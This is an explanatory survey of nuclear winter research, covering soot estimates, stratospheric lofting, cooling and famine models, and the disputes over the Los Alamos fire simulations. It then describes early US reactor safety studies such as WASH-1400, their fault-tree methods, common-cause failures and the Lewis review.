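Toon, Robock and Turco modelled a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, aimed mainly at cities. They assumed that the burned area grows in proportion to the yield, which gives 86.6 square kilometres per weapon, and arrived at 180 Tg of soot. Extra weapons add less and less soot because the most crowded districts come first on the target list. In an attack on the US with 2,000 weapons, the first 661 would produce half the soot.

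### How the smoke reaches the stratosphere

Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 10 to 17 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so smoke that gets there can stay for years. The height of the smoke therefore matters about as much as its mass.

The heat of the fire first carries the smoke upward. Toon and colleagues calculated that the Hiroshima fire released more than 1,000 times as much heat as the bomb, over several hours. To judge how high smoke would rise, they used the heights of forest-fire plumes, an estimate that the cloud over burning Hamburg in 1943 reached 9 kilometres, and simulations of fires of different widths. They concluded that smoke from a 15-kiloton weapon would probably reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In such simulations a good part of the smoke spreads out lower down, but for the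 climate calculation they assumed that all the soot began in a layer at an altitude of roughly 9 to 14 kilometres.

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) put 5 Tg of this soot into a three-dimensional climate model. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes of 4 degrees of latitude by 5 of longitude, in 23 layers up to 80 kilometres, and connects it to an ocean with 13 layers. They released the soot on 15 May in a single column of boxes above Pakistan. They ran the model three times, for ten simulated years each, with different starting weather, and compared the average with a 30-year run without smoke.

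In the simulation, the soot absorbed sunlight and warmed the surrounding air, which rose and carried the soot with it almost to the top of the stratosphere. Because the soot rose so high, its mass took six years to fall to about 37 percent of the starting amount, compared with one year for the particles from a typical volcanic eruption. Models from the 1980s either fixed the height of the smoke or had too low a ceiling to show this rise.

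The starting height mattered less than one might expect. When Robock and his colleagues released the soot in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, about half of it disappeared within 15 days, but the rest still rose into the stratosphere. However, their model's grid boxes were hundreds of kilometres wide, much larger than a real smoke plume, and they acknowledged that this might be too coarse to simulate the lofting properly.

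The model reproduced the observed lifetime of particles from volcanic eruptions well, which is good evidence that its winds and particle removal are realistic. The comparison is only weak evidence about self-lofting, because volcanic particles absorb little sunlight and so hardly heat the air. Wildfire smoke in the stratosphere is a closer analogue for self-lofting.

### From soot to lost sunlight

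Optical depth measures how strongly a layer of particles blocks light. It equals the mass of particles above each square metre multiplied by their extinction, the area over which one gram intercepts light. If the optical depth is τ, the share of sunlight that passes straight down through the layer is e^(−τ).

The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Spread evenly over it, 5 Tg of soot comes to 0.0098 grams per square metre. Robock and colleagues used an extinction of 9 square metres per gram, so

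τ = 0.0098 × 9 ≈ 0.088,

and the layer removes about 8 percent of the direct sunlight. For 150 Tg, the amount that analysts commonly use for a war between the US and Russia,

τ = 0.294 × 9 ≈ 2.65,

and the layer removes about 93 percent. Thirty times as much soot therefore blocks only about eleven times as much of the direct beam. Each extra gram can act only on the light that the rest of the soot has let through. Another 150 Tg would raise the loss from 93 to 99.5 percent. This is why the Livermore review expected smoke beyond about 300 Tg to lengthen the cold without making it much worse.

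These percentages count all scattered light as lost, although some of it still reaches the ground. Soot scatters about 31 percent of the light it intercepts. Counting only the light it absorbs, the losses are 6 and 84 percent. But the sun is rarely overhead, and slanting light passes through more soot, which increases the losses. Other material in the smoke can also coat the soot, and Toon and colleagues note that a transparent coating typically makes soot absorb about 50 percent more light. Researchers have measured the extinction of fresh soot, but they assume how city smoke would change over several years in the stratosphere.

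### From lost sunlight to cooling

In Robock's simulation with 5 Tg, the sunlight absorbed at the surface, averaged over the Earth, fell by up to 15 watts per square metre. The largest eruption of the twentieth century, Mount Pinatubo in 1991, caused a peak loss of about 4. The world was 1.25°C cooler for several years and still 0.5°C cooler after a decade. Rain and snow decreased by about 10 percent. The interiors of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain regions, cooled by several degrees in the first summer after the war. The three runs differed little, so chance variations in the weather do not explain the result.

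Robock and colleagues also tried 1 Tg, and after a year the changes in temperature and rainfall were about a fifth as large. This fits the optical calculation, in which dimming is nearly proportional to mass while the layer is thin. So for a small war, an error in the source term causes a nearly proportional error in the cooling. For large wars, the resulting error is proportionally smaller. Toon, Robock and Turco report that 75 Tg, less than half the total for their US–Russia war, would already bring temperatures like those of the last ice age.

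Climate models have improved since 2007, but the soot amounts used in them have changed less. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) draws on simulations with a finer grid, 66 atmospheric layers and a top at 140 kilometres. These simulations still assume 5 Tg of soot for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the US and Russia. A more detailed climate model cannot correct a wrong estimate of how much fuel burns. Scientists at Los Alamos have disputed the 5 Tg figure.

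### From cooling to famine

Cold, dim light and lack of rain harm crops, and an early frost can kill them before they ripen. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) used the climate model's output in models of major crops and wild fish stocks for six simulated wars producing between 5 and 150 Tg of soot. In the smallest war, global calorie production fell by 7 percent over the first five years.

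How many people starve depends on both how much food is produced and what countries do with it. Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade would stop and that each country would keep its harvest for its own people, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains. They compared several ways of dividing crops between people and livestock, and allowed for people to eat some crops now grown for fuel and to waste less food. They found that such measures would help only a little.

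On these assumptions, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the US and Russia. The 2 billion estimate is for larger versions of the India–Pakistan war, which produce several times more soot than the 5 Tg case.

The assumption that trade ends has a large effect. If the world shared a 7 percent loss equally, everyone would eat slightly less and few would starve. But if exporting countries kept their grain, a country that buys half its food abroad would lose that half as well as part of its own harvest. Food also could not be sent from places where crops still grow to places where they have failed.

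Rivers and co-authors (2024) assumed instead that trade continues and food producers adapt quickly, and they calculated that most or all of the famine deaths could be prevented. They differ from Xia and her colleagues mainly on what people would do, so better data on soot or temperature would not resolve the disagreement. Xia's team estimated the deaths if countries close their borders and change little, while Rivers's team estimated how many people could be fed if governments and businesses cooperate and act fast.

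The plausibility of each set of assumptions probably depends on the war. After a small war in South Asia, most of the world's ports, banks and fertilizer plants would still be working, and trade could continue if governments allowed it. After a war between the US and Russia, many of these would be gone, along with two of the largest grain exporters. Continued trade and rapid adaptation could save more lives after this larger war, but they would also be harder to achieve.

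## How the nuclear winter estimate has been revised since 1983

Scientists have revised the 1983 estimate both down and up. In the mid-1980s, three-dimensional climate models predicted milder cooling. From 2007, newer models predicted that the cooling would last much longer. Since 2018, the main dispute has been about how much soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere.

### Milder cooling, 1984 to 1991

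Several groups soon replaced the single-column TTAPS model of 1983 with three-dimensional ones, in which heat from the oceans moderated the cold, especially near coasts. At Los Alamos, Robert Malone and colleagues (1985) also simulated the weather's effects on the smoke. Rain removed much of it, but in summer, sunlight heated the rest and lifted it above the rain. Including the oceans and rain therefore weakened the estimated cooling, while including the rising smoke prolonged it.

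In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reappraised the theory in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. In their three-dimensional model, the cold was shorter and much less severe than in the TTAPS baseline war, and they compared it to autumn instead of winter. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions of 1983 very improbable, but still thought failed harvests could hurt countries far from the fighting. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, reports that the large US and international reviews of the period similarly moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing, but confirmed that a superpower war would cool the planet catastrophically. Edward Teller, by then a leading critic of the theory, did not directly contradict the predicted cooling, but argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know whether it would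 happen.

Scientists could study a real smoke cloud in 1991, when retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. The wells burned for months. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Near the fires the sky went dark at midday and temperatures fell by several degrees, but little smoke reached the stratosphere, and the damage Sagan had warned of did not occur.

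Sagan's forecast for the Kuwait oil fires was wrong, but the fires were a poor test of the calculation for burning cities. Each well was a small, separate fire, and a narrow plume mixes with cool air and stops rising sooner than one several kilometres wide. The fires do count against one of the 2007 simulations, in which soot released near the ground still reached the stratosphere in large amounts. That comparison is loose, though, because the simulation released 5 Tg of soot at once and the wells released theirs over months.

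### Longer cooling and smaller wars, 2007 to 2019

After the Cold War, most scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects for nearly two decades. When Robock, Toon and their colleagues returned to the question in 2007, they studied a new scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons. Their model, unlike those of the 1980s, extended high enough to show the soot rising to the top of the stratosphere and lasting for years.

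Michael Mills and colleagues (2014) put the same 5 Tg of soot into a newer model that also calculated ozone chemistry. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) summarizes their finding that, in the simulation, surface temperatures fell to the lowest average in 1,000 years and frosts shortened the growing season by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years. The upper ocean lost so much heat that some effects could last more than two decades.

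In 2019 Toon and colleagues assumed a larger war, in which India would use 100 strategic weapons against cities and Pakistan 150, and estimated that it would produce 16 to 36 Tg of soot. Most of the increase from 5 Tg comes from the growth of the two countries' arsenals, not from new evidence about how cities burn.

### The Los Alamos simulation

All these studies assumed that the soot started high in the atmosphere. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires instead. They kept the 2007 scenario of fifty 15-kiloton weapons on each side. They used one set of programs to model the fireball and the spread of the fire from about 400,000 ignition points, then entered the resulting amount of soot at each height into a global climate model.

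The researchers needed a detailed map of buildings and vegetation, and chose a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia. Hess explains that the data were available for Atlanta and that a nuclear weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target.

In the simulations by Reisner and colleagues, the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, low enough for rain to remove most of it within two months. In the simulations by Mills and colleagues, 60 to 70 percent of the soot entered the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. Reisner and colleagues found statistically significant effects on global surface temperature only in the first five years. These effects were much smaller than in earlier work, and none of the runs produced a nuclear winter.

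They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed at 9 to 13 kilometres, as the earlier studies had assumed, and found similar cooling. Since the two groups largely agree about the climate effects of the same soot at the same height, their disagreement must be about the fire and the plume.

### Fuel load and type of fire

In a 2019 comment, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen argued that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge under a single rising column that draws in air from every side. Experience from the Second World War suggests that this requires a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, with half the buildings alight at once, wind below 3.6 metres per second and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, far more than the simulated Atlanta suburb had.

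| Place or simulation | Fuel, kg per m² |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos target area, as Robock's group calculated it | 1.4 |
| The whole area in the Los Alamos simulation | 9.1 |
| Minimum for a firestorm | 40 |
| Wood in Hamburg before the 1943 firestorm | 120–470 |
| Top 50 urban targets in India and Pakistan, as Toon's group estimated them | 126–945 |

The critics raised three further objections. The simulated air was dry, so the plume gained no heat from condensing water. The simulation covered only 40 minutes, while the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. They also thought the wind was too strong.

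In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team answered that the surface wind was 2.4 metres per second, below the firestorm limit. To test the objection about fuel, they ran two more simulations. The fire produced about twice as much soot with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, about four times the original load, and about six times as much with 720 kilograms. They attribute the smaller increase in soot than in fuel to a dense fire using up the nearby oxygen faster than fresh air can flow in.

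They conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most large buildings are concrete. The blast would knock many of these down, and the rubble would smother the fire. They defended the simulation's short duration by arguing that paper and other light materials burn fast and send soot high, while furniture and heavier items smoulder for hours and their smoke stays lower. They agreed that condensation needed more research, and pointed out that the resulting rain might wash out more than the 20 percent of soot that their critics assumed.

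Wartime city fires offer some support for both groups. Hiroshima had a firestorm, and its buildings were mostly wood. Nagasaki did not have one, probably because of its uneven terrain. The assumption that every 15-kiloton weapon would burn an area like Hiroshima's is therefore doubtful even for the two cities that nuclear weapons have destroyed. Hamburg, however, had many solid masonry buildings and still burned in a firestorm, though its attackers used conventional bombs and left less rubble to hinder the fire.

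The soot totals also look more alike than they are. The Los Alamos team assumed that all burned fuel became soot, which they say overstates soot production by a factor of 10 to 100. Toon and colleagues assumed that 2 percent did. At that rate, the Los Alamos fires would yield about 0.07 Tg. Toon's 6.6 Tg is what remains after rain removes a fifth of the soot, so the fires must emit about 8.3 Tg. At 2 percent, that requires burning about 410 Tg of fuel, roughly 110 times as much as in the Los Alamos simulation.

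The Los Alamos team assumed that all fuel turned to soot and called this an upper bound. The assumption limits the soot from each kilogram that burns, but not the soot in the stratosphere, which also depends on how much fuel burns after the first 40 minutes and how high the smoke rises.

Ross sees a divide between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who have generally predicted severe cooling, and those at the weapons laboratories, who have questioned it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine. He complains that outside scientists learn about the laboratories' work only from talks and publications, and critics have also complained that the Los Alamos data and code are hard to obtain. Hess, by contrast, describes Reisner presenting his work at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in November 2019 and asking other scientists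 to help reduce the uncertainties. Reisner reported there that his newer simulations had produced no firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago, even with a 100-kiloton weapon. Outsiders need the code and data to check either group's assumptions about fuel, which cannot be judged by who employs the scientists.

### Fuel density, moisture and the height of the plume

Wagman and colleagues (2020), a group that included scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, repeated the exercise with different models in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated individual plumes in moist air and fed the soot into a global model. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, rain and other processes quickly cleared the soot and the global climate did not change. When 160 kilograms burned per square metre in 100 simultaneous fires resembling historical firestorms,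 soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface.

So a laboratory that had criticized nuclear winter in the 1980s found that it could happen if cities burn as Hamburg did. Much depends on how much fuel burns. Toon and colleagues estimated that the Pakistani target areas held 280 kilograms of fuel per square metre. If the true load is half that and half of it burns, the amount burned is 70 kilograms per square metre, which lies between the two cases. Even in the severe case, the loss of sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. The duration therefore depends on the climate model as well as on the fire.

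Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, examined how weather affects the height smoke reaches. They ran sixteen simulations of fires with a radius of 2 or 4 kilometres, varying the wind, humidity and stability of the air. Moisture had the largest effect and raised the smoke, while faster winds and more stable air kept it lower. The densest fuel in their model was heavy logging debris, at 13 kilograms per square metre, so their fires resemble forest fires more than burning cities. The simulations also omitted the removal of smoke by rain, which would have offset some of the effect of moisture.

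The reason moisture matters so much is that rising air cools as it expands. Dry air loses about 10°C per kilometre of ascent. The air around it gets colder with height too, but typically by only about 6°C per kilometre, so a dry plume loses roughly 4°C of its extra warmth with each kilometre it climbs. Over the tropics the stratosphere begins at about 15 kilometres or higher. A plume that starts its climb at 1 kilometre must rise another 14, and therefore needs to begin

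14 × 4 ≈ 56°C

warmer than its surroundings. This calculation assumes that the plume does not mix with the air around it. With mixing, a fire 10 kilometres in radius needs an excess of about 66°C, and one of 1 kilometre needs about 300°C.

Simulated firestorm plumes in dry air are too cool, by a factor of two or more, to reach the stratosphere, and a bigger fire does not fix this. That fits the Los Alamos simulations, in which only about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere with either the lightest or the heaviest fuel load. In moist air, water vapour condenses as the plume rises and releases enough heat to carry it into the stratosphere.

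For estimating the smoke's height, the dry air is therefore a more serious flaw in the Los Alamos study than the choice of an Atlanta suburb. Correcting it would lift the soot higher, but nobody knows by how much, because the clouds that lift the smoke can also rain it out. The National Academies listed this removal by rain as a major unknown. The effect would also depend on the season, since the air over much of India and Pakistan is far wetter during the summer monsoon than in winter.

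### What wildfires confirm

Forest fires in British Columbia in August 2017 sent smoke into the stratosphere. Pengfei Yu and colleagues tracked it by satellite in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume* (2019). The smoke rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Their model could match that rate if about 2 percent of the smoke's mass was soot that absorbed sunlight. The fires thus confirmed self-lofting, in which smoke rises because sunlight heats it. This effect is central to the 2007 simulations, and volcanic eruptions could not test it.

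The observations also led to a correction in the other direction, because the smoke disappeared faster than a standard model had predicted. Reactions with ozone apparently destroyed its organic material. City smoke also contains organic material, but nobody knows how much relative to soot. A plume with more organic material absorbs less sunlight for its mass and may rise more slowly.

KIT's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights* describes smoke from Australia's 2019–20 fires that rose as high as 16 kilometres. When a high-resolution simulation included the fires' heat and moisture, it reproduced the complex smoke structure that satellites observed. In related simulations of these fires, storm clouds formed abruptly once the fire gave off more than 50 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Published estimates for the wartime fires are about 20 for Hiroshima and 70 for Hamburg,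 on either side of this threshold. The threshold would differ in other weather, but it suggests that a moderate error in estimating a fire's intensity could change whether a model predicts that the smoke stays low or reaches the stratosphere.

Wildfires cannot show how much soot a burning modern city would produce, because they burn wood and leaves rather than plastics, fuel oil and furniture inside concrete buildings. They also advance along a front, while a nuclear explosion ignites a wide area at once. The Canadian fires put only a few thousandths of a teragram of soot into the stratosphere, so they provide little evidence about the effects of 5 Tg, and even less about those of 150 Tg.

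The height smoke must reach to enter the stratosphere also depends on location. The stratosphere began at about 11 kilometres over Hamburg, but it begins at 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. A plume that entered the stratosphere over Canada might have stopped well below it over South Asia, though the smoke could still rise further if sunlight heated it before rain removed it.

### The National Academies review of 2025

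Congress ordered an independent review in the defence authorization act for 2021, and the National Academies carried it out. The committee first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the source term, then reviewed the public research on every step from the explosions to their effects on society. It published its findings in June 2025.

The committee did no modelling of its own. It proposed scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single detonation, but did not estimate the soot, cooling or deaths from any of them. According to Ross, it also largely avoided saying which existing studies were more credible. The committee gave no single estimate because uncertainties compound along the pathway and the models of several steps lack validation.

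The attack scenarios have also changed. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, but the committee thought they would more likely fire about half. It reasoned that a country at war would keep weapons in reserve to deter others, as studies in 1975 and 1985 had also assumed. How much this reduces the soot depends on which targets are struck first. If the attacker starts with the most crowded districts, as Toon and colleagues assumed, halving the attack removes much less than half the soot.

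An attack on missile silos and airfields outside cities could produce much less smoke than an attack on cities. The committee called for more detailed scenarios with a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, and asked the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, to convene the experts. This leaves part of the work to an agency that Ross considers an interested party.

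The committee's main recommendation was to compare the models stage by stage, as climate scientists do when they study global warming. The groups working on each stage would find the lowest and highest plausible results, and those working on the next stage would start from that range. For the regional war, the Los Alamos, Livermore and university groups would use the same city, fuel and weather, and compare their plumes before anyone calculated the cooling. This comparison could show how much of the disagreement comes from dry air and how much from fuel.

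The committee found that scientists know much less about fuel in cities than in forests, and it asked for better maps of urban fuel and field measurements of smoke. It did not rank its many recommendations, but it identified fires, emissions and human behaviour as areas of relatively large uncertainty. Surveying the contents of buildings in Karachi or Delhi would probably improve the regional estimate more than refining the climate model again.

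In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales. Its report is due in 2027 and will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Ross notes that China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the panel and that the United States abstained.

### What the estimates leave out

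Congress excluded radioactive fallout from the National Academies' review, and the soot studies also leave out deaths from fallout. Weapons that explode at or near the ground throw up debris that returns as intensely radioactive fallout within 24 hours. This fallout could kill people far from the blast and make farmland unusable. A war aimed at buried missile silos might therefore cause little cooling but a lot of fallout, so ranking wars by soot alone could be badly misleading.

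The famine models mainly cover sunlight, temperature and rain, and do not fully account for the loss of fertilizer, fuel, machinery, electricity and ports. These losses could reduce harvests even if the Los Alamos team is right and hardly any soot reaches the stratosphere. Hess also points out that a regional war could draw in other countries, in which case the estimate for 100 weapons would describe only the war's first stage. Other omissions make the estimates too pessimistic. Farmers might plant hardier crops or move production to warmer regions, and firefighters might contain some fires at the edges of a damaged city.

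The harvest figures also leave out damage to the ozone layer. Soot heats the upper stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In simulations by Mills and colleagues, the heating exceeded 80°C, and a regional war destroyed 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and could harm crops, sea life and people. The National Academies found that earlier ozone calculations had not properly treated the organic material in smoke, so these percentages may change.

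Researchers have begun to estimate the health effects of ultraviolet radiation separately. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* estimates thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, even after a war confined to India and Pakistan. That is small compared with the famine estimates, but it covers only one disease in three countries. After a war that produced 150 Tg of smoke, the extreme ultraviolet exposure would also come later than the cold, because the smoke would at first block ultraviolet light along with other sunlight. Exposure would become extreme only as the smoke thinned, before the ozone had recovered.

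## Reactor safety studies built from fault trees and event trees

The nuclear winter calculations assume that a war happens and estimate only its effects. The first American study of a reactor disaster similarly assumed a large release of radioactivity and estimated the harm it could do. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced the study in 1957, while Congress was preparing a law on liability for nuclear accidents. Its report, WASH-740, described a reactor that suddenly loses its cooling water, after which the emergency cooling fails and so does the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, gives the calculated toll as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

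The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely a catastrophic reactor accident was. It settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC also wanted a probability to go with this figure and obtained two estimates. The first, based on the short operating record, was at most one major accident in 500 reactor-years, which would allow up to two a year among 1,000 reactors. The second combined judgement with some failure data and ranged from one in 10⁸ to one in 10¹⁶. The low end of that range is 20 trillion times smaller than the first estimate. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless,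 and the agency did not publish the update.

Until 1966, the AEC could argue that the containment would hold whatever happened inside it. That year, its advisers recognized that the molten core of a large new reactor might break through. The case for safety then depended on a meltdown being improbable, so the AEC needed a credible way to calculate the probability.

### From component failures to deaths

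In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, that year. No commercial reactor in the United States had yet released a large amount of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team started from small failures that do happen, such as stuck valves and pumps that do not start.

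Fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes, were developed by Bell Labs in 1962 for the US missile programme. When any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure, their probabilities roughly add up. When all of them must occur together, their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Suppose a backup generator is under repair 0.6 percent of the time, fails to start in 1.4 percent of attempts and stops too early in 1 percent. Any of these leaves the plant without that generator, so its probability of failure is about 3 percent. Rasmussen's team took such numbers from reactor records and from other industries, and used engineers' judgement where records were sparse.

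The fault trees supply the probabilities for an event tree, which starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. Each path through the tree is one scenario, and its frequency is the initiating event's frequency multiplied by the probabilities along the path. According to Wellock, the study's main innovation was combining the two kinds of tree.

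The team then sorted the core-melt scenarios into release categories, each with its own source term (the amount and kind of radioactive material that escapes). A consequence model combined the releases with weather records and census data, and calculated the deaths, illnesses and property damage for each of the 140,000 combinations.

### Two generators and a shared fault

After a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, and most plants need electric pumps to remove that heat. A hypothetical plant has two backup generators, either of which can run the pumps. When the plant loses outside power, each generator fails with probability 0.03. If the failures are independent, both generators fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

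Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators. The probability of a shared failure is 0.003. Each generator also fails on its own with probability 0.027, so the probability that both do is 0.027², or about 0.0007. The total is about 0.0037, four times the earlier result.

| After a loss of outside power | Independent failures | A tenth of failures strike both |
|---|---|---|
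| Both generators work | 0.9409 | 0.9437 |
| Only one works | 0.0582 | 0.0525 |
| Neither works | 0.0009 | 0.0037 |

Each generator still fails 3 percent of the time, so engineers who test them one at a time would not notice the shared cause. It also makes a third generator much less useful. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the probability of losing all power from 0.0009 to 0.000027. If the shared cause disables all three, the probability falls only from 0.0037 to about 0.0030.

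This error carries through the rest of the event tree. If the plant loses outside power once in ten years, and the crew restores it in time in nine out of ten blackouts, the core melts about once in 111,000 years when the failures are treated as independent and once in 27,000 years when the shared cause is included.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components. A fault tree shows some of these causes. For example, a fuel tank that serves two generators appears under both of them. Analysts can more easily miss a mechanic who adjusts both generators wrongly, or a flood in the generator room.

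A dispute over reactor shutdown systems shows how much the assumption can matter. Around 1970, General Electric estimated the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought one in 1,000 was more realistic for the shutdown system. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor, and duplicate relays of the same make could not prevent that kind of failure.

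### What WASH-1400 found

Rasmussen's team estimated a core damage frequency of about one in 20,000, meaning one expected core-melting accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation. They gave an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. With 100 reactors in the country, the chance of a meltdown at any of them would be about one in 200 each year.

The estimated probability of a meltdown surprised even Rasmussen. It was higher than the one in a million that many in the AEC had expected. The sudden break of a large pipe, the accident regulators had worried about most, contributed little to the risk compared with small leaks, human error and unplanned shutdowns.

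The estimated consequences were more reassuring, as the team expected a typical meltdown to kill nobody soon after the accident. They put the probability of an accident with ten or more early deaths at one in three million per reactor-year, so only about one meltdown in 150 would be that deadly. The worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, was close to WASH-740's toll, but the team now gave it a probability of about one in a billion.

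The executive summary estimated that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill that many. The comparison counted only early deaths. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the team also expected about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. These would be hard to detect among the 17,000 the same population would have anyway, but they would outnumber the early deaths in many accidents.

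Some of the consequence estimates had risen sharply since the draft of August 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) explains that the team had used a wrong value for how quickly weathering removes radioactive caesium from the surroundings. Correcting it raised the average number of delayed cancers about sevenfold and the area people would have to leave tenfold. Both increases were well outside the draft's error band for consequences, which was a factor of three. The core damage frequency changed much less, from six to five in 100,000.

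The draft put the yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design allowed for at between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and the chance that an earthquake at the design limit would lead to a meltdown at 1 to 10 percent. The team concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk and did not analyse them further. The regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) called this treatment too shallow. Multiplying the highest values gives a yearly chance of an earthquake-caused meltdown of one in 100,000, a sixth of the draft's total core damage frequency, while multiplying the lowest gives one in 100 million.

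The same reviewers thought the core damage frequency itself was substantially too high, because the team had often treated a partial failure as a complete one. But they noted that the team reported medians, the middle values of its probability distributions, and that the means were about twice as large.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In response, the NRC formed a group of seven in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reported in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that they could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error bounds, a factor of five, were greatly understated, but they had no better number.

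The reviewers found errors in both directions and could not determine the net effect. The study team had probably underestimated common-cause failures and could not show that its list of scenarios was complete, which would make the result too low. Its cautious regulatory assumptions and the little credit it gave operators for improvising would have the opposite effect.

Lewis and his colleagues were harshest about one method for common-cause failures, writing that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods fail to enter the core, Rasmussen's team began with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for a single rod. If the rods are independent, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred affects all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team multiplied these two values and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average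 would have been about 500 times higher.

They preferred an estimate NRC staff had made from experience. The staff counted one disabled shutdown system in 659 reactor-years and calculated a failure probability per demand four to five times higher than WASH-1400's. So the error in the final shutdown estimate was probably much smaller than the arithmetic for the rods suggests, though a single event is weak evidence too.

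On 22 March 1975, before the final version of WASH-1400 appeared, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama tested the study's treatment of shared causes. The fire began with a human error and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the crew had lost control of all eleven valves that kept the reactor's pressure low. The only pump still adding water was too small for the long term, but the crew repaired the valves in time.

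Rasmussen's team added an analysis of such fires to the final version and calculated that the Browns Ferry fire had a one-in-300 chance of melting the core. Part of the calculation treated the failure of the last four valves as a random event with a 63 percent chance of happening earlier than it did. The valves actually failed because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula would give a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol about a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

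The Browns Ferry fire also made them doubt that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by staff added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 implied. But they credited the crew with saving the reactor, and thought the study had probably underrated what operators can do in an emergency.

Despite these objections, the group found fault trees and event trees sound and said the NRC should use them more, particularly to decide which safety problems deserve attention. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use them to show with high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than the limit set by experience.

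The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, defended the numbers. It compared WASH-1400 with its own earlier reviews and concluded that the study could be too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and that its mean was most likely 12 times too high. EPRI agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13 by its estimate, but thought most of the error was on the pessimistic side.

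### The regulator's withdrawal in 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings in a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank scenarios, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a regulatory decision.

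Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed WASH-1400 had understated its uncertainty. Two months after the commission's statement, the accident at Three Mile Island began with the kind of small failures and human errors that the study had identified as important.

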